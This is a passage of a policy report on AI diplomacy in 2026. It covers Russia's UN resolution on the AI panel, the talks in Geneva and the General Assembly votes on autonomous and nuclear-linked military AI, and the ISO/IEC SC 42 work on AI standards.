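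Russia is not part of the bilateral talks. In October a Russian deputy foreign minister expressed concern about the American decision to rename AI "super intelligence", according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the state news agency Sputnik. The new name matters little so far, but if the two governments in the talks choose the vocabulary between themselves, they may later choose the rules that way too.

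### The vote of 24 November 2026

In autumn 2026, Russia put its position into a draft UN resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the two bodies that the General Assembly had created a year earlier. The Second Committee, where all 193 members deal with economic matters before the full Assembly does, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release.

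Russian media reported 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is probably right, because it implies that 183 countries took part, the same number as in another vote at that session. The committee voted on 24 November, New York time. EconoTimes gives 25 November, but Vesti published the result at 6:31 that morning in Moscow, when it was still 10:31 in the evening of 24 November in New York.

The Russian mission said the 13-point draft was meant to take stock of the panel's and the dialogue's first year "in an intergovernmental format" and to confirm that governments supported them, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The text affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. It also stresses technology transfer, help with building technical capacity, cultural and linguistic diversity, digital sovereignty and narrowing the digital divide. Another clause,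 quoted by the newspaper Kommersant, requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

The draft covers only non-military uses of AI, as does the panel's mandate. This was also convenient for Russia, which had voted with the United States against a UN resolution on military AI in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Published accounts suggest that the draft contains little about frontier AI, and they mention no new duties to test models, report accidents or limit training.

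Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the text. Parlamentskaya Gazeta lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the countries that voted for it. The United States voted against it, along with its main allies, including EU members, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

The size of the opposition to Russia's draft was much more unusual than the fact that it went to a vote. Votes have become common in the Second Committee, which voted on 12 of the 13 texts it approved at that session. It had also voted on nine of another 12, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), and the United States opposed several of them.

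| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian draft on AI, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |
| Trade and development, same session | 134 | 3 | 47 |
| Sand and dust storms, same session | 179 | 3 | 1 |

In February, only Paraguay voted with the United States. Nine months later, more than 50 countries sided with Washington over a Russian text that was supposed to express support for the panel. Most of them still held the same view of the panel but objected to what Russia was doing with it.

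### What the other governments objected to

The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This probably refers to open-source AI. RAPSI reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, listed "excessive attention" to open-source technology among the complaints that Russia had tried to address during the negotiations. The subject matters commercially because the leading American companies mostly keep their best models proprietary, while China's best models can be downloaded and Russian developers build on Chinese ones.

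Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. That process is presumably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed the lack of consensus.

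This procedural objection has some substance. Other delegations accused Russia of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue, which governments had not negotiated. If a resolution repeats some of the co-chairs' sentences and leaves out others, it gives the chosen ones a status that governments never agreed to. A yearly stocktaking by governments could also give them the kind of political influence over the panel's work that rich countries had resisted when they negotiated its rules. A government that disliked a finding about state surveillance, for example, could use each stocktaking to complain about it in a UN text.

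Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and added proposals from several regional groups. In the debate, Russia denied that the draft created duplicate processes. After the vote, Chumakov blamed countries that did not want the text to prioritize helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. He told Sputnik that Western opposition was especially clear in discussions of technology sharing and development aid. That may well be true of the United States, which opposed several development texts that week. It is less convincing for Canada or the EU, whose stated objections were different.

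Some countries outside the West had doubts too. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because the text did not secure money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue. This objection was awkward for Russia because its draft was meant to serve countries like Zambia, which gain little from a paragraph about inclusion if their delegations cannot afford enough staff or travel.

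The full Assembly still has to consider the draft. It was due to do so in December 2026, and by 5 December there was no report of a vote. The Assembly usually confirms what the committee has approved, because every UN member sits on the committee. Abstentions don't count towards the result, so if no other country changed its vote, at least 22 of the 47 abstaining countries would have to vote against the text to defeat it. Even if the Assembly adopts the resolution, it will only be a recommendation.

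### The cybercrime precedent

Critics of Russian diplomacy say initiatives like this one are part of a pattern in which Russia uses UN processes to weaken language on human rights and to divide Western countries from the rest. Their main evidence is the UN convention against cybercrime, which began with a Russian proposal.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that Russia belonged to until 2022, opened an international treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. Russia refused to join, partly because one article allows investigators in some circumstances to obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government. It proposed a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly agreed to start negotiations by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Russia's AI draft also received 79 votes in committee seven years later.

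The United States and the EU had voted against the negotiations but took part once they began. Russia's draft included offences such as extremism and the "rehabilitation of Nazism", which would have helped governments prosecute people for what they wrote. Negotiators left those offences out. The crimes listed in the final text are mainly hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

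The argument about rights continued to the end. In August 2024 Iran asked the negotiators to delete a sentence that barred interpreting the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights. They refused by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia voted to delete it, and its delegation complained that the treaty was "oversaturated" with human rights safeguards. Even so, no country blocked the final text. The Assembly adopted it without a vote that December, and more than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The EU, Britain, China and Russia all signed, but the United States did not.

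Human rights groups still had serious objections. The convention requires countries to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country decides which crimes meet that test. A government that punishes criticism of its leaders with five years in prison could use the treaty to ask for a critic's messages. The receiving country may, but need not, refuse if it believes the purpose is to persecute someone for political opinions.

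This history supports part of the critics' charge. Russia tried to weaken the rights language, and a narrow majority was enough to start a process that ended in a treaty. But the treaty was much more protective than Russia wanted, because its opponents kept negotiating and won most of the important votes. American allies could do the same with AI. If the United States refuses on principle to attend UN negotiations, its diplomats cannot win such votes.

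The AI draft offers less support for the charge. Its human rights clause closely follows the American resolution of 2024, although published summaries include nothing like that resolution's call to stop using systems that break human rights law. Still, Western delegations' objections in November were about procedure and technology, not rights. The phrase "digital sovereignty" deserves more suspicion because a censor can use it to justify blocking foreign chatbots, although for a small country it may mean not depending on a single American cloud company.

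Chumakov said that Russia had not set out to split the consensus on AI. Russia may indeed have preferred consensus, since a text that passed without a vote would have been a greater success for Moscow. But it went ahead with the vote knowing that dozens of countries would oppose the draft. If Russia aimed to divide Western countries from one another, it failed, because nearly all of them voted the same way. The vote did divide the much larger group that had supported the panel in February, and that group is the panel's best protection against the United States.

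### Can the rest of the world go ahead without Russia?

The simplest view is that Russia's consent hardly matters. Rules for frontier AI have to apply to the companies that train frontier models, and Russia has none. It supplies no essential chips or chipmaking machines. It is also too far behind to add much to the danger of an AI race. An agreement between the United States and China to test their most capable models before release would be nearly as useful if Russia did not sign it.

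This view holds up well for the risks of building frontier models, but not for the risks of using them. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber emergency team reported that hackers had attacked the country's officials with malware that used an AI model to write its commands. The team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which the malware reached through Hugging Face's platform. Russia had not trained the model, so a limit on training in Russia would not have prevented the attack. Restrictions on what Alibaba published or what Hugging Face hosted might have made it harder, and neither would need Moscow's agreement.

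Foreign police, however, depend on Russian police to arrest criminals and terrorists who misuse AI from Russian territory, because the Russian constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Russia has sometimes helped. In January 2022, for example, its domestic security service, the FSB, detained members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended.

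Warnings about terrorism have survived better. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about a possible attack on large gatherings in Moscow. Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. More recently, Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported that the FSB had received another American warning about an attack planned in Moscow. Similar warnings about AI, such as one about a group using it to make a pathogen, would be useful and would not require Russia to join a treaty. But the 2024 case shows that a warning achieves little when the recipient suspects the sender's motives.

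Russia has much more power over anything that goes through the Security Council, and it has already used its veto to end a monitoring body. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the Council on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. By early 2024 North Korea was supplying Russia with ammunition for the war in Ukraine. That March, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew the panel's mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. Later that year 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN. It can publish evidence, but other countries have no duty to the Council to cooperate with it.

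An AI inspectorate whose mandate depended on the Council could end in the same way. Its founders could avoid this by setting it up through a treaty or an Assembly resolution, but Russia could still veto any Council sanctions on a country that broke the rules. Forums that work by consensus have a similar weakness. In August 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document of a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied. A dispute unrelated to AI could block an agreement on AI just as easily.

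Governing AI in nuclear weapons requires Russia's consent. Russia and the United States hold nearly 90% of the world's warheads, and New START, the last treaty that limited their arsenals, expired in February 2026. Biden and Xi's promise about human control of nuclear weapons does not cover Russian forces or a mistake by a Russian early-warning system.

Russia might also react to the race itself. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state about to lose might attack first. They were writing mainly about the United States and China, but Russia has even less chance of winning and a far larger arsenal than China. The danger depends on whether Russian leaders believe AI will soon give a rival a decisive military advantage. If they do, an agreement that shows them what the leading countries are doing could matter more than one that limits Russia's own AI.

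Russia could also become a refuge for developers trying to escape an agreement. If the United States and China capped the computing power for training a model, a company might look for a country that had plenty of electricity and was outside the agreement. Russia has large gas reserves and experience in building nuclear plants. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, has promoted the advantages of Russian energy for AI, according to Vesti. The obstacle is again chips. Russia would need about 11 shipments as large as the one Bloomberg reported to match xAI's 2024 data centre, and frontier developers now use much larger sites. Smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide, but it would become unnecessary if China made enough good chips and chose to export them to Russia.

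Russia has potential support for the texts it sponsors for developing countries, many of which share its dislike of depending on a few American companies. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's September debate, up from five in the debate four years earlier. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that AI governance must attend to developing countries' needs and prevent a new divide.

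But Russia has not been an especially successful sponsor. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 both passed without a vote, and the American one had more than 120 co-sponsors. Russia's draft had four, and its 79 votes were well short of the 134 for the trade text at the same session. Russia also cannot offer what poorer countries most want, because it is short of chips itself. An offer of computing time from China, or even from a single large American company, would probably do more for Zambia than anything in the Russian draft.

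Russia's choices would depend a good deal on China's. If the United States and China agreed on limits and China withheld its chips from countries that refused to join, Russia would have little chance of building a frontier model outside the agreement. It could still use its veto and download older models, but staying out would mean opposing its most important partner. Vesti reported in September 2026 that Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's Foreign Ministry, expected Russia and China to work closely together on AI. Negotiators who want Russia's signature may therefore make more progress by talking to China than to Russia, except on nuclear weapons, where China cannot promise anything on Russia's behalf.

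## Have the United States and Russia accepted any limits on military AI?

Neither country has accepted a binding limit written specifically for military AI, but both have accepted some general statements. In 2019, for example, they endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which hold that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Governments have since tried to go further through talks in Geneva, votes in the General Assembly, a series of summits and debates in the Security Council. The United States supported much of this until 2025 and now mostly votes with Russia against it.

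### Why civilian AI bodies leave out military uses

The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue leave out military AI, as do some other international AI rules. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence. Governments insist on these exemptions partly because they don't want civilian regulators examining their weapons, and several of the civilian agreements would probably not exist without them. The UN also has a separate committee for disarmament, the First Committee of the General Assembly.

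Armies now use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American forces used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The UN panel can assess how well such a model finds flaws in software or follows instructions, but its mandate does not cover how officers use the model to choose targets. A civilian rule that made companies report serious accidents might also not cover battlefield accidents.

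### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, which each party can join or refuse. The parties decide by consensus, and they last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

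In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group had to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations' views converged or diverged. The draft defined autonomous weapons, prohibited those that nobody could use lawfully, and required human judgement and control over the rest. For example, commanders might have to limit a weapon's types of target, the area it covers and how long it operates.

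The group finished in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia, which both preferred voluntary guidelines.

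The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It is a newsletter article from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what that was. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

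At about 2 a.m., delegates considered a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

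The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that others might view it less favorably, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

The change of verb probably matters less than the long argument over it suggests, because Russia or the United States could have blocked the finished protocol even under a mandate to negotiate. Dropping the reference to prohibitions and restrictions is more serious. The parties no longer agree on what the instrument is supposed to do, and a set of voluntary guidelines would satisfy the new mandate.

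### Votes in the General Assembly

No country can block a resolution in the General Assembly, so votes there show more clearly what each government wants. The Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee usually votes in early November, and the full Assembly votes in December. The table uses the committee's votes for 2023 and 2026 and the full Assembly's for the other years.

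| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Not against |

The United Nations lists the opponents and abstainers for 2023, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists them for 2024. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). For 2026, Løvold names the five opponents (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) but not the nine countries that abstained. China, which abstained in earlier years, may have been one of them.

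The resolutions have become more demanding, but support for them has hardly changed. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. A year later it arranged talks in New York, the first on this subject to include every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 it asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". In its 2026 text, the committee called on them to "advance to negotiations".

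In the same session, the United States also changed its vote on a much milder text, so this progress towards a treaty may not fully explain why it turned against the resolution. The milder text was a general resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had first proposed in 2024. According to the United Nations, 165 countries voted for the 2024 version in committee, six abstained, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The 2025 version added three days of informal discussions in Geneva, which UN officials expected to cost $77,600. The Dutch delegate said that his government did not presume any fixed endpoint.

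The Assembly adopted this text by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States joined Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea in opposing it. The American delegation said the text might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association. The Trump administration made the same complaint about civilian AI bodies that autumn. Its general hostility to UN governance of AI explains its vote against three days of talks better than the resolution's contents do.

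### Would new law add anything?

The United States and Russia both say that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions before attacking. If a drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, it is illegal to send it to hunt soldiers in an inhabited village, whatever software it runs. Their diplomats have also argued that it is too early to define a technology that is still changing, and that more accurate weapons could spare civilians.

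UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records Russia's reasons for opposing the Dutch and South Korean text. The Russian delegate said that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors, so it was unacceptable to exaggerate the dangers. He called "responsible use" an exclusively Western approach, with criteria not found in the laws of war. He also objected to applying human rights law to military AI and to giving companies and campaign groups a role in the discussions. Belarus, which abstained, complained that the text did not define its main concepts.

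Iran also abstained, but its reason is hard to reconcile with Russia's. It said that governments understood too little about military AI to claim that existing law fully applied. If Iran is right, existing law might leave gaps for a treaty to fill, which would weaken the usual argument against one.

China has said for years that it could support a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines those weapons very narrowly. In its 2022 proposal, an "unacceptable" weapon must, among other things, be impossible for a person to stop once launched. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under a ban that used this definition.

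Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, objects that autonomous weapons leave a machine to determine where, when and against what to use force. Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. They would allow others only under meaningful human control. Such a treaty could settle how much a commander must know about what a weapon will attack before launching it, a question existing law leaves open.

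The campaigners have the better argument on that question. Existing law can be used to condemn a massacre afterwards, but it doesn't settle whether an officer may release a weapon over a city for six hours and let it find its own targets. The claim that definitions are premature has also become harder to defend since September, when the CCW's parties agreed on one. But campaigners don't have a good answer on compliance, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update can turn one into the other.

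Løvold cites a survey in which 94% of British respondents favoured a treaty on AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a treaty, and respondents were not asked what Britain should do if Russia refused to sign.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, an American official urged Russia and China to match that promise. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to control such decisions, but their governments did not sign a joint agreement or arrange any way to check compliance.

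Russia has not made an equivalent promise. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in the same month as the Lima meeting, says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This implies a human decision, but the doctrine is Russian policy, which Putin can change by decree. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to transmit launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Officers reportedly still have to act before it launches anything, though outsiders cannot confirm how it works today.

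In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until countries eliminate the weapons. Six of the nine nuclear powers voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The other three nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

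Britain, France and the United States opposed this resolution even though they had promised human control themselves. Their promise covered human involvement in actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covered entire command systems, including early-warning software and communications links. The nuclear powers also dislike Assembly texts that treat eliminating their arsenals as the goal. The Arms Control Association connects the American vote to the Trump administration's resistance to international controls on AI in general.

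This wider scope is justified because, as the Arms Control Association explains, false or corrupted data could "poison" a system that advises nuclear commanders. If software misidentified a satellite launch as an attack, it could generate a warning that missiles would land in twelve minutes. Leaving the final decision to a president, as Biden and Xi promised, would not prevent the president from acting on that error, with little time to discover it.

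On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference. Bessent's account of the understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting suggests that Trump and Xi at least accept the principle of human control between themselves, but Russia was not part of that understanding.

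### Summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, whose declarations are voluntary. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that called for human control of nuclear weapons decisions. China declined to endorse it but made much the same promise to Biden two months later, so it may have objected more to the forum than to human control.

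The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

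At the first summit the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries, mostly American allies and partners, have joined, but Russia and China have not. The countries that joined promised, for example, to check that their weapons comply with the law, test military AI thoroughly and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version mentioned human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 did not.

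These are sensible practices, and most well-run armed forces have their own reasons to follow them, such as keeping weapons from attacking the wrong side, so the declaration probably changed little in the countries that joined. In the First Committee, Russia complained that the summits were not inclusive. That is a fair criticism of the guest list, but Russia also opposed the 2025 resolution on discussions in Geneva that every UN member could attend.

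### Debates in the Security Council

Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the subject belonged there and said that specialists needed years to discuss it elsewhere. The United States, under Biden, organised another meeting in December 2024. South Korea held a high-level debate in September 2025. Its delegate in the First Committee said that around 80 member states and observers took part. Guterres told that meeting, "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm." The United States rejected global governance of AI at the same debate.

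In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Such meetings let smaller countries question powerful companies in public, but they have not led to a resolution. The Council is unlikely to limit American or Russian weapons, because either country can veto a resolution.

### What the wars in Ukraine and Iran have changed

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone with software that recognises its target can finish an attack after losing the signal. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army that gave up autonomous navigation while its enemy kept it would need many more drones for each hit.

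A human usually still chooses the target before the software takes over. Activists say that armed forces have used drones that find and strike targets independently, but in only a few cases so far, the Associated Press reports. Letting the software choose the target would be a fairly small step, because the same camera and software that follow a tank could also search for one. Armed forces have more reason to take that step each time jamming improves.

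The war also affects countries that generally support international law. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Of the six, only Poland still abstained in December 2025. But by then, fear of Russia had led Poland, Finland and the Baltic states to decide to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Russia never joined. Governments near Russia will reasonably ask why they should accept a new ban that Russia rejects.

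In Iran the main issue was the speed of targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

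Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. If so, Maven is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in Geneva, and the treaty that campaigners want would probably not have covered the strike on Minab. Many officers can review targets at the same time, so the pace alone doesn't prove that each had only seconds to decide. But it shows why "human control" needs a fuller definition. Without one, an officer could meet the requirement by approving a long list of suggested targets without time to check them, which provides little protection.

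The wars have made a treaty seem more urgent to many governments, but the armies that use autonomous weapons now find one less attractive. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, attributes the calls for a treaty to the spread of these weapons in Ukraine, Iran and several other conflicts. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said after the Geneva conference that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". The United States and Russia would give up more under a treaty than most of its supporters, because they now have combat experience with military AI that those supporters lack.

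### When Washington and Moscow vote together

Since 2025 the United States and Russia have both voted against all three kinds of UN General Assembly resolution on AI and weapons, which cover autonomous weapons, military AI in general and nuclear command. Russia has opposed each kind since it was first introduced. The United States voted for the two that existed in 2024, then against both in 2025, after Trump took office.

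The United States and Russia disagree on some other arms control issues. On the day in December 2025 when both countries opposed all three AI texts, the United States and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution on preventing an arms race in space, while Russia cast the only vote against one supporting the landmine treaty. Russia and China also opposed a text on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, which the United States did not oppose. The United States and Russia also give somewhat different reasons for their positions on AI. The United States mainly objects to global control of a technology in which it leads, while Russia mainly objects to what it regards as Western rules and forums.

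A different American president could therefore return the United States to its 2024 position fairly easily. That would add one vote to a majority of more than 160, and it might bring American experts and money back to the voluntary summits. It would not produce a protocol in Geneva as long as Russia refuses to negotiate one. Supporters would have to persuade Russia or write a treaty outside the CCW, which Russia could not block but would not be bound by.

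## Can rival powers share technical standards and safety tests?

American, Chinese and Russian engineers have worked together on international AI standards since 2018. They work through SC 42, a joint committee of two non-governmental organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its parent committee founded it at a meeting in Vladivostok and chose an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. Its members first met in Beijing. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reported 40 publications and 61 active projects. Diplomats in Geneva have achieved much less on military AI, which may suggest that technical work can go ahead when political talks are stuck.

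### How engineers write a standard

Countries join SC 42 through their national standards bodies, each of which has one vote. Under ISO rules, a proposal for a new standard needs the support of a majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must nominate experts to work on it. These experts form a working group and write the drafts. They are supposed to give their own professional opinions, not speak for their governments. The committee then comments on the drafts until it reaches consensus, which ISO defines as no important group still firmly objecting, even if some members disagree.

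National bodies then vote on a nearly final text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. SC 42 had 49 participating members in 2025, including the United States, China and Russia. If only those 49 voted, blocking a standard would take 13 negative votes, so none of the three could do it alone. An approved standard is still voluntary unless a government writes it into law, as Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* explains, or a customer insists on it.

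Setting international standards is slow. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, put the usual time at 18 months to three years or longer. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 approved the project for its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in October 2020. ISO published the standard in December 2023. OpenAI's best model was GPT-3 when the work began, and GPT-4 had been out for nine months by the time the standard was published. A committee can revise a standard at any time, but typically does so only every five years, according to Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*.

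### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI. It applies to a frontier developer and to a hospital that buys diagnostic software. The organisation must adopt a policy on AI, decide who is responsible, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the organisation must justify any it omits. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic announced that it had received a certificate in January 2025.

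The certificate shows that a company has a procedure for handling risk, but not how much risk it will accept. Suppose two certified developers each discover that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. One cancels the release, while the other adds a filter and releases it. Both could keep their certificates if they followed their own procedures and documented the decision. This flexibility is reasonable in a standard that also has to suit hospitals, but it means certification does little to restrain a race.

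The most important gap for frontier models is that no ISO standard specifies which dangerous capabilities a model must lack before a company may release it. Leading American companies have written their own thresholds, and in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a Chinese framework with different ones. SC 42 is working on a series of standards for testing AI systems, but under its plan the part on systems that continue learning after training is at least five years away. The plan lists artificial general intelligence only as a potential topic for that period.

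SC 42 has made a more promising start on incident reporting, one of its new areas of work. A common form could record what a system did, when someone noticed and whom it affected, without revealing how the model works. The planned alert channel between the United States and China needs something like this. Fort also thinks incident response plans would suit an arrangement that includes both countries. She would leave safety thresholds to a smaller group with similar values and risk tolerance, because it could agree on them and update them faster. That is probably realistic, but thresholds set without China would not bind Chinese developers, who are the closest behind the American ones.

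### Competition inside the committees

Outsiders cannot calculate how often the United States, China and Russia vote together in SC 42, because ISO generally shows detailed ballot results only to members. But one public record, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), shows that in October 2024 the United States and Britain objected to a proposed standard for describing machine learning models, with Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. Seven countries abstained, including France and South Korea. The record gives no reasons, and Ma had already edited an earlier document for the committee, so the objections may have been purely technical. The project apparently continued, since the next year's plan included work on model descriptions.

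China does not dominate SC 42. Americans held four of the 19 posts listed in the 2025 plan, people from Ireland held four, a Chinese expert held one and Russians held none. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the committee's secretariat and Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. Russia was due to host a meeting in St Petersburg in 2021, but it was held online because of the pandemic.

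Across all ISO and IEC committees, the trend is less favourable to the United States. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has become the most active participant, while American engagement has levelled off or declined. Greater participation is not in itself evidence of undue influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise reviewed 15 submissions to the American government, mostly from industry associations, and found only one that described a case of undue Chinese influence. Two others acknowledged that the concern existed. Some associations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China.

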